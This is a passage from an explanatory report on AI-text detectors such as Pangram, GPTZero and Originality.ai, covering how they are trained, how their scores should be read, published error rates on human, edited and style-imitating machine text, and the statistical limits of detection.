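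Emi and Spero found that as they added more pairs, accuracy levelled off at around 400,000 examples and stayed below 98% even at a million, because most human and AI texts are easy to tell apart and the network learns nothing new from them. Emi and Spero therefore search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing, a procedure called hard-negative mining.

1. The developers train a first classifier on a sample of human texts and their mirrors.
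2. They run it over a pool of millions of other human texts.
3. They collect a sample of the texts that it wrongly flags as AI, up to 10,000 for each type of writing.
4. They generate a mirror for each of these and add both the human text and the mirror to the training set.
5. They retrain the classifier and repeat the process until a new version is no better than the previous one.

By Pangram's own figures, this cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts held out of training. But those texts came from the same collections as the training pool, so the figure measures the classifier's performance on familiar kinds of writing.

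Which kinds of text are familiar to a detector depends on its training data. Pangram's contained about 28 million human documents in 2024, of which 15 million were reviews, 7 million came from books and 300,000 were creative writing. GPTZero's 2026 overview of its training data lists 16 million news texts and 8 million web articles, with no separate category for books or fiction. Pangram limited its human documents to 2021 or earlier so that AI text would not be mislabelled as human. This is a sensible precaution, but it excludes writing by people who picked up "delve" or "underscores" from reading chatbot prose. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that trained classifiers can do badly on models missing from their training data, and that tests on familiar material give overly optimistic results.

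### From the output to a label

GPTZero's classifier gives a whole text three probabilities, for Human, AI and Mixed, and the largest determines the label. The company then changes low-confidence AI and Mixed predictions to Human, because most users never set a threshold and a false accusation can do serious harm. A "Human" verdict from GPTZero may therefore mean that the classifier rated AI most likely, but with low confidence.

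GPTZero also scores individual sentences. A separate feature, Deep Scan, highlights the sentences that most raised or lowered the document's AI probability. The company checked it on 100 documents and found that deleting the highest-ranked sentences lowered that probability. A highlighted sentence influenced the verdict, but a model didn't necessarily write it.

Developers can retrain a detector's network or move its threshold at any time, so the same chapter could get a different label months later. Epoch AI notes that developers update their detectors without notice, and it recorded the exact version of each one it tested. A publisher who wants to defend a decision later would need to record the version too.

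### How software scores a whole book

Detectors can process only a limited amount of text at once. GPTZero splits anything longer into consecutive, non-overlapping windows, gives each window a verdict, and combines these into one verdict for the document. Adam and colleagues name the average, the median and the maximum as ways to combine them, but don't specify which one GPTZero uses.

The method used to combine window scores can change the verdict. Suppose a detector gives five windows of a text AI probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.10. The average is 0.24 and the median is 0.05, either of which would suggest a human author. The maximum is 0.97, which would get the whole text flagged because of a single window.

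Another approach is to label every window and report the share with each label. An 80,000-word novel has 200 windows of 400 words, and if the detector labels 24 of them as AI, it reports the novel as "12% AI". This figure doesn't show where the 24 windows are. They could fill most of three consecutive chapters, which would suggest that the author had a model write those chapters, or they could be scattered singly through the book. A list of results by chapter is therefore more informative than one figure for the manuscript.

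Researchers use the same kind of share to study books in bulk. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. They sorted the books into "no AI text" (0% detected), "light AI text" (up to 25%) and "substantial AI text" (above 25%). They report that their findings about the market held when they moved the 25% cutoff. The zero cutoff is less reliable for any one title, because a single wrongly flagged window moves a book out of the first group. Using the full text still improves on an earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues say relied on 1,000-word previews, because a preview would miss an author who wrote the first chapter herself and generated the rest.

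Windows also have to be long enough to judge, so they are imprecise when human and machine writing are closely mixed. In the texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, a 400-word window would contain about 20 switches between person and machine but get only one label.

### Edited text, "Mixed" and "AI-assisted"

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. Heterogeneous mixed text has clear borders, as when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. Homogeneous mixed text corresponds to AI-edited prose. When a model rewords a person's paragraph, every sentence has the person's idea in the model's phrasing, so no border exists.

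EditLens, developed by researchers at Pangram Labs and two universities, estimates how heavily a model has edited a text. The researchers took human texts from before the release of ChatGPT and had models edit them with instructions ranging from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Rewrite all of this in different words". They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of their two measures converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and calculates the distance between them. Distances up to 0.03 score 0 (no editing), distances of 0.15 or more score 1 (fully AI-generated), and values in between scale evenly, so a distance of 0.09 scores 0.5. The researchers trained a network to predict this score from the edited text alone, since a publisher seldom has the original.

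EditLens gave sensible scores when the researchers tried it on 1,768 texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly. Texts edited with the instruction "Fix any mistakes" scored lowest, and those edited with "Summarize this" or "Make it more detailed" scored highest. Edited text may be detectable partly because of familiar AI vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. For one version of EditLens, that study classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and above 0.63 as AI-generated.

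A mid-range score doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. When people revised machine-written texts, the EditLens score fell by 0.33 on average. A machine draft that a novelist has thoroughly reworked (LLM-drafted prose) can therefore score in the same range as her own draft after a model has polished it (AI-edited prose).

A single score can also fail to distinguish heavy editing of a few passages from light editing throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) separately measures the share of the text that a model touched and how heavily it changed those parts, then multiplies the two. A chapter scores 0.2 if a model rewrote a quarter of it at an intensity of 0.8, or edited all of it at an intensity of 0.2. MixDetect scores individual words to tell these cases apart, and its overall score ranks texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does.

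GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses the label "Mixed" for documents that contain both human and AI text. It puts human text that a model has polished in a separate class, "Polished", which it counts as AI. The company's instructions for creating polished examples include a request to improve spelling and grammar. If the classifier can't confidently identify the kind of AI text, the software uses the broader label "AI". An author who wrote every sentence and asked a chatbot to correct her grammar could therefore see the verdict "AI".

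Pangram reports a separate "AI-assisted" share, which Adam and colleagues describe as the part of a document that AI has polished. Researchers disagree on how to treat these in-between labels. Unlike Dycke and colleagues, Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a failure to detect, because the AI passages it tested were entirely model-written.

### What the percentage on the screen means

A result of "50% AI" could mean that the detector attributes half the text to a model with certainty, or that it gives the whole text a 50% chance of being AI-written. Adam and colleagues use this example to explain why GPTZero has a separate Mixed class. Products differ in which kind of number they show, and Originality.ai, another commercial detector, shows a third kind.

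| Detector | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | AI share | The part of the text labelled as AI-generated |
| GPTZero | AI probability | How strongly the classifier favours AI over Human and Mixed for the whole text |
| Originality.ai | Confidence | The estimated chance that the label is correct, whether the label is AI or human |
| EditLens | Score | The estimated extent of AI editing |

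None of these figures is the probability that the author used AI. If Pangram flags 12% of a novel's windows, that doesn't mean there is a 12% chance the novel was LLM-drafted. The novel contains AI text if the flags are right, and may contain none if they are wrong.

GPTZero adjusts its output so that the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right on the company's own collection of 27,000 texts. A publisher can read that confidence as the chance that a manuscript is machine-written only if AI text is about as common among its manuscripts as in that collection. If a detector were tuned on a collection in which half the texts are machine-written, a score of 90% would mean that nine machine-written texts get that score for every human one. Among manuscripts of which only one in ten is machine-written, human texts are nine times as common as AI texts. About nine human manuscripts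 would then score 90% for every nine machine-written ones, so a manuscript with that score would have only an even chance of being machine-written.

Even a perfectly accurate percentage would describe only the text and would not show what the author did. Jaenada's use of ChatGPT for technical research could not show up in any score. Conversely, a novelist who had never used a chatbot could get a high score because a translator or copy-editor ran the final file through one.

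## How often are detectors wrong?

The best commercial detectors now catch nearly all unedited text of a few hundred words that a model wrote from a simple prompt. They also rarely flag human writing. In the largest test described here, one of them flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. They make more errors on short passages, human writing that a model has polished, machine text that imitates a particular author, and text from models they were not trained on. Many free tools are much less accurate, and some flag almost everything.

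### The tests that gave detectors a bad name

In January 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a classifier for AI-written text. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors that year. None reached 80% accuracy, and all of them mistook some human writing for AI writing and some AI writing for human writing (cited in Garland 2026, *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*).

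In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

People also often quote the study's finding that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. That figure partly reflects the number of tools. If seven detectors each flagged a random 10% of human essays, about half of the essays would be flagged by at least one. The 61% average is a better measure of how a typical tool did, and it is still high.

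Predictable wording seems to have caused the detectors' errors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study as a chapter, shows that the essays all seven tools misjudged had significantly lower perplexity (more predictable wording) than the others. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary in the American pupils' essays, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them.

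### Non-native writers since 2023

Later tests of commercial detectors have mostly not found the same gap. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. The study found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS English test scores.

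The essays ran from 250 to 500 words, and the researchers counted only "AI" verdicts that GPTZero gave with high confidence. A university that also acted on less confident verdicts would probably wrongly accuse more people. Applicants to a competitive programme taught in English probably also write more fluently than the average TOEFL taker.

Short texts may still be a problem. Turnitin, whose detector is common in universities, reported in response to the 2023 study that its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites this result, which comes from the company itself. The paper also notes that the evidence on autistic writers is so far anecdotal, so it is not known how often detectors misjudge them.

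Public detectors, which researchers release for anyone to run, can still do as badly as the tools of 2023. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. The manuscripts came from the files of Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The table shows how many manuscripts from 2018–2022 some of these detectors flagged.

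| Public detector | Manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (raw word probabilities) | 99.8% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 93.1% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 88.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show that these tools are biased against non-native writers in particular. A detector that flags more than 90% of these manuscripts would probably flag much academic English, whoever wrote it. The low figure for Binoculars doesn't prove that it is a good detector, because it may miss a lot of machine text.

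### Length, genre and the choice of threshold

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 texts that people had written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at about the same length. The researchers scored all the texts with the 2025 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and with an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a much older model.

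The first comparison used a threshold of 0.5, the middle of the scale, for every detector. Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the RoBERTa classifier 95%. Depending on which model wrote the machine texts, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them, GPTZero 0.3% to 2.9% and Originality.ai 2.7% to 37%, with its worst result on Claude Opus 4.

Jabarian and Imas then calculated the best threshold for each detector in each genre. The table gives the resulting error rates, with a range where the rate varied by genre or model.

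| Length of text | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels and résumés, about 800–1,000 words) | False positives | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| | False negatives | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Medium (blogs and news, about 200–460 words) | False positives | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
| | False negatives | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Short (reviews, about 80–130 words) | False positives | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
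| | False negatives | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% |

The detectors were less reliable on passages under 50 words. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written passages and GPTZero up to 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. GPTZero also missed up to one in five machine-written restaurant reviews.

Publishers will probably see more errors than the table shows, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose each threshold on the same texts they used to measure errors, which favours the detectors. For novels, the best threshold for Originality.ai was 0.003, so a passage could count as AI-written with a score below 1%. No publisher would choose that threshold without already knowing which passages were AI-written. Second, the human novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so Pangram's zero error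 rate on these excerpts is only weak evidence of how it would perform on a thriller someone wrote in 2026.

### Policy caps

The same score means different things in different products, so comparing them at one threshold can mislead. Jabarian and Imas propose starting with a policy cap, which is the largest share of human texts that an institution is willing to flag by mistake. The method has three steps:

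1. The institution picks a cap, such as 0.5%, or one human text in 200.
2. For each detector, it finds a threshold that keeps false positives within the cap on a set of known human texts.
3. It compares how many machine-written texts each detector still misses at that threshold.

When the researchers capped the share of human texts wrongly flagged at 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the texts from each of the four models. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had given about 14 human texts scores near the top of its scale, so to stop flagging those, the researchers had to raise the threshold until it flagged nothing. When they relaxed the cap to 1%, GPTZero missed 0.2% to 2.9%.

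A small test can't show that a detector meets a very strict cap on false positives. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000 wrongly flagged, but they had only 1,992 human texts, so a single error would be a rate of 0.05%. A publisher that wants a rate as low as 0.01% would need tens of thousands of known human texts to check it.

The researchers suggest that a strict cap on false positives also suits institutions that allow light help such as grammar correction, because the detector is then less likely to flag text edited that way. However, it may miss more texts written entirely by machine.

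### Human writing from before ChatGPT

Old texts are the cleanest way to measure false positives, because no chatbot can have written them. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, pasted ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier into five detectors. Pangram gave every article 0%, and Originality.ai gave each 0% or 1%. Grammarly's detector gave eight articles 0% and the other two 7% and 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with four articles above 50%, including an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai scored every article between 71% and 100%.

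Ten articles are enough to show that a detector is bad. If Sidekicker.ai wrongly flagged only one human text in ten, the chance of it flagging all ten independent articles would be about one in ten billion. Ten articles can't show that a detector is good, because one with the same 10% error rate would get them all right about a third of the time. The Guild also tested no machine-written text, so a program that labeled everything "human" would have scored perfectly.

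In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022. The passages came from 99 well-known writers, five from each, and were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 flagged none of them. Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. Its false positive rate for fiction was therefore about 10%, which would be a serious problem for a literary publisher.

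The Authors Guild argues that experienced writers are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, because models learned from polished prose and a controlled style may resemble a model's. Originality.ai's results on fiction fit that concern, but the other two detectors' results count against it, since Epoch's authors were accomplished writers and neither tool flagged any passage.

Two larger tests give similar results for Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran version 3.3.2 on 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran version 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English texts, and it flagged none (*Frontier models need only one text*). Those texts included 657 essays by people learning English, whose writing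 the 2023 tools often misjudged. One of the second paper's authors works at Pangram Labs.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 versions | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 versions | 495 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0% | not tested | not tested |

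A 0% error rate in a test doesn't mean the detector never errs. With no errors in 495 independent texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and with none in 9,687 it could be as high as about 0.03%. Epoch took five passages from each author, so the passages are not fully independent and its result is less certain than their number suggests.

Originality.ai's results changed more than the other detectors' between the two tests that included it. In 2025 it flagged almost no human writing but missed a lot of machine text. In 2026 it flagged 4% of human writing and missed almost no machine text written from plain prompts. The tests used different texts, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the change would fit a decision by its makers to catch more machine text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which ranks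 Pangram first of seven detectors, also found that Originality.ai caught more machine text but flagged more human text.

None of these figures covers the human writing that publishers now receive. Desai and colleagues tried to get closer to it with 1,000 news articles published after the models they tested had come out. Pangram labelled 812 human, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those. No one can confirm who wrote the articles, so we can't tell which was right where the two disagreed.

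Error rates are also harder to judge in other languages, so publishers working in French or German have less evidence to rely on than those working in English. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human texts out of their false positive count, including everything not in English, because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. With these texts included, Pangram still correctly classified 99.9% of the human writing.

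### Asking a chatbot

Editors sometimes skip the specialised software and ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote a text. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered correctly only 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

On the 9,687 human texts, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about 0.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper open model, flagged 2.2%, so the choice of chatbot matters a great deal. Desai and colleagues used a long prompt that asked the models to quote evidence before giving a verdict, and found that this order improved accuracy. An editor who pastes in a chapter and asks a one-line question may get a less reliable answer.

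### Machine text in a particular author's style

Epoch AI also measured how much machine text the three detectors miss. It had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write two passages for each of the 99 authors. For the first, the model received five real passages by the author and wrote something new in the same style. For the second, it received only a short request on the same topic, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind. The table shows the share that each detector missed.

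| Machine-written passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Style imitation, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style imitation, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Style imitation, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Style imitation, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The first row agrees with a smaller check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), where Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Companies that sell detectors usually quote tests of this kind, and the results are sound. But an author who wants a model's help with a book has good reason to show it earlier chapters, so tests in which the model imitates an author's style may be closer to what publishers receive.

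The overall figures for imitation average three genres equally, which hides a large difference between them. The 1–5% error rate for fiction is more relevant to a fiction publisher, and the 24–29% rate for scientific writing is more relevant to a journal. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave a detector fewer signs of AI writing once a model has picked up an author's habits. In the worst single result, Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientists, though that group had only 33 passages.

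These rates also depend on Epoch's decision to count a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would have lowered the miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero. A publisher that follows up every "Mixed" result should expect the lower rates. Epoch would have counted "Mixed" as an error on human text, but neither tool gave that verdict for any of the 495 human passages.

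Developers can make a model imitate an author by showing it a few samples or, more thoroughly, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen texts, such as the author's complete works. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two approaches on literary excerpts of up to 450 words. Detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that had only received instructions and examples, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The low miss rates that Epoch found for fiction therefore don't apply to a model trained on the author's own books. Fine-tuning takes more effort and money than typing a request, so it is probably rare among submitted manuscripts, but I know of no count.

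### Text that software has disguised

Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that reword machine text so that detectors will classify it as human. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine texts through one of these programs and tested the detectors again. GPTZero, which had missed very few of the originals, missed between 26% and 77% of the reworded texts, depending on the genre and model. Originality.ai missed 2–21%. Pangram missed none of the reworded novel excerpts and résumés, and at most 5% in any other group.

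A newer study found that disguised text could get past Pangram too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific abstracts that models had rewritten. Once the abstracts were disguised, Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of them. The two studies used different kinds of text at different times, and either difference could explain the different results. Jabarian and Imas expected detectors and disguising tools to keep overtaking each other, so they called for regular public audits.

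A program that disguises AI-written text can damage the writing, which gives an attentive editor another way to notice the disguise. In one sample that Jabarian and Imas print, a bill's "uncertain fate" became its "unclear destiny". In another, the program added a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic".

### Human writing that a model has polished

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested a range of detectors on human texts that models had polished to different degrees. The detectors often labelled even minimally polished text as AI-generated and had trouble telling light polishing from heavy.

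Karr and colleagues tested the two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts from 2013–2015, and neither flagged any of the originals. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 15% before editing and 80% after, while GPTZero flagged 9% before and 49% after. The researchers don't call the flags on unedited abstracts errors, because the original authors may have used AI.

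The 64% is a false positive rate only if AI-edited text doesn't count as AI. If it does, Pangram missed the other 36% of these authors.

Desai and colleagues drew on 24 public datasets and counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In the lightest case, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a set amount. The researchers therefore left Pangram out of the results for edited text, so the accuracy of about 98% they report for it covers only the other kinds of text.

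A human editor can also change a detector's score. Park and colleagues compared authors' original manuscripts with versions revised by native-speaking editors at Wordvice, whose rules forbade them to use AI for rewriting. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%, so the two detectors evidently respond to different features of the prose. More heavily edited manuscripts tended to show larger shifts in score. The study didn't test commercial detectors, so it can't show whether copy-editing would change a result from Pangram or GPTZero.

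### Models that the detector has not seen

New models appear every few weeks, and Nakajima and Mizuno measured how this affects detectors. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts. Then they trained their own detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the model version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested this way, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. These two models' vocabularies differed most from those of their nearest predecessors, so a change in word habits seems to matter more than the passing of time.

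Adding each new model to the training data helps, but it has drawbacks. When the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one caught, they wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed 34% of the abstracts written by Muse-Glimmer.

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites by each model to Pangram 3.3.2, the version that had flagged one human abstract in 5,000. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, so an "AI-assisted" label counted as a detection. The miss rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

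Epoch AI had tested the same version of Pangram, which missed none of the plainly prompted passages. Much of the difference in miss rates probably comes from the task. Epoch's models wrote about 500 words from a short request, while Nakajima and Mizuno's reworked a researcher's own abstract, usually in no more than 250 words. Reworking an abstract is much closer to what a scientist does with a chatbot, so a journal should expect miss rates nearer to Nakajima and Mizuno's. It is uncertain how far their figures apply elsewhere, because they tested only one journal's abstracts and no models from Anthropic or Google.

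Detectors do better on the newest models when the task is easier. Originality.ai reports in its *AI Studies* that its detector caught all 1,000 texts the company had generated with GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. It also caught all 1,000 by GPT-6 Luna and 999 of 1,000 by GPT-6 Sol. The company ran the test itself, and these figures cover only machine text, so they don't measure how many human texts the detector would flag at the same settings.

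Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so the miss rates for Muse-Glimmer apply to a version that journals can no longer use. Version 4.1 caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written texts that Desai and colleagues collected. Most of these texts came from public datasets that developers may have used to train their detectors, so the researchers also tested 200 stories too recent to have been in the training data. Accuracy on those stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

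An update can also make a detector worse on older models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. They advise journals to retest their software on both old and new models whenever a new one comes out.

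## What can a detector's score prove about one book?

A detector's error rate describes how often it misclassifies texts whose origin is already known. A publisher with a flagged manuscript knows the result and wants to know the origin. To estimate how likely it is that an LLM drafted the manuscript, the publisher also needs the base rate, the share of comparable manuscripts that LLMs drafted. No detector can determine that share from a single text.

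### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of LLM-drafted manuscripts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written ones. A publisher runs it on 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them LLM-drafted. The detector flags 90 of those and four or five of the 900 that people wrote, so about 95% of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 were LLM-drafted, it would flag nine of them and about five human-written ones, so about 65% of its flags would be right. The table adds a detector with a 5% false positive rate.

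| LLM-drafted manuscripts | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 90 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged manuscript is LLM-drafted are the odds before the check, multiplied by the share of LLM-drafted text that the detector catches and divided by its false positive rate. A flag from the better detector multiplies the odds by 180 (90% ÷ 0.5%), so odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1.8 to 1.

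Publishers rarely know their base rate, but they can estimate it from the share of manuscripts that the detector flags. The estimate is that share minus the false positive rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false positive rate. If the better detector flags 9.45% of manuscripts, the estimate is (9.45 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5), or 10%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate correction of this kind to web pages, using pages from before 2022 to estimate its detectors' error rates. The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the detector's true false positive rate were 5%, the estimate would fall to about 5%.

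When a publisher checks a manuscript because an editor was suspicious, the odds that an LLM drafted it are already higher than average, provided the suspicion rests on something the detector doesn't measure. An editor who finds the prose formulaic may be reacting to the same predictable wording as the software, and counting both would count the same evidence twice.

A second detector may add little evidence if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Visokay and colleagues found that the errors of the commercial Pangram 4 were too closely tied to those of an open version of Pangram to treat the two as separate readings, so they paired the open version with Binoculars, which works on a different principle.

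### How far apart human and machine text are

Better software can improve these odds only up to a limit, which depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. The usual measure of that overlap is total variation distance, or TV. For any property a text can have, such as containing the word "underscores", the gap is the share of AI texts that have it minus the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest gap that any property, however complicated, could produce. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

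The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is the largest possible difference between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that have a given property. Being flagged by a detector is one such property, so the share of AI texts a detector flags, minus its false positive rate, can never exceed TV.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common measure of detector quality. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their bound is:

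AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula comes from a graph that plots the catch rate, the share of AI text caught, against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve, out of a total area of 1. Since the catch rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, the curve can't enter a triangle in the top-left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from 1 gives the bound.

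| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.995, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would miss at least 9% of the AI texts.

Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about whether the total variation (TV) between human and machine text is small in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and they support this with two experiments. One used an artificial language. The other compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with human web text, after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible. The larger models came closer to the human text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection will work only until models approximate human writing well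 enough.

That has not happened with text from simple prompts. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the human ones, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.97 or more between the two. One likely reason for this gap is that training a model towards raters' preferences moves its wording away from ordinary human writing.

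The theorem is most likely to matter to a publisher when someone trains a model on one novelist's books to imitate her. It covers any two sources, including the novelist and that model. Detectors caught only 3% of the literary excerpts from such fine-tuned models. This doesn't prove that the TV is small, since a better detector might find differences that these missed.

### Whether more text helps

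The best-known reply to Sadasivan and colleagues is that a detector can look at more than one passage. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the passages are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI passages approaches 1 as the collections grow, however small it is for a single passage. The text required grows with 1/TV², so halving the single-passage distance requires about four times as much text.

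Suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 55% of machine-written passages and 45% of human ones, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. A detector judging by one passage would be wrong 45% of the time. If it checked whether the habit appears in more than half of 100 passages, it would be wrong about 16% of the time. With 300 passages, it would be wrong about 4% of the time.

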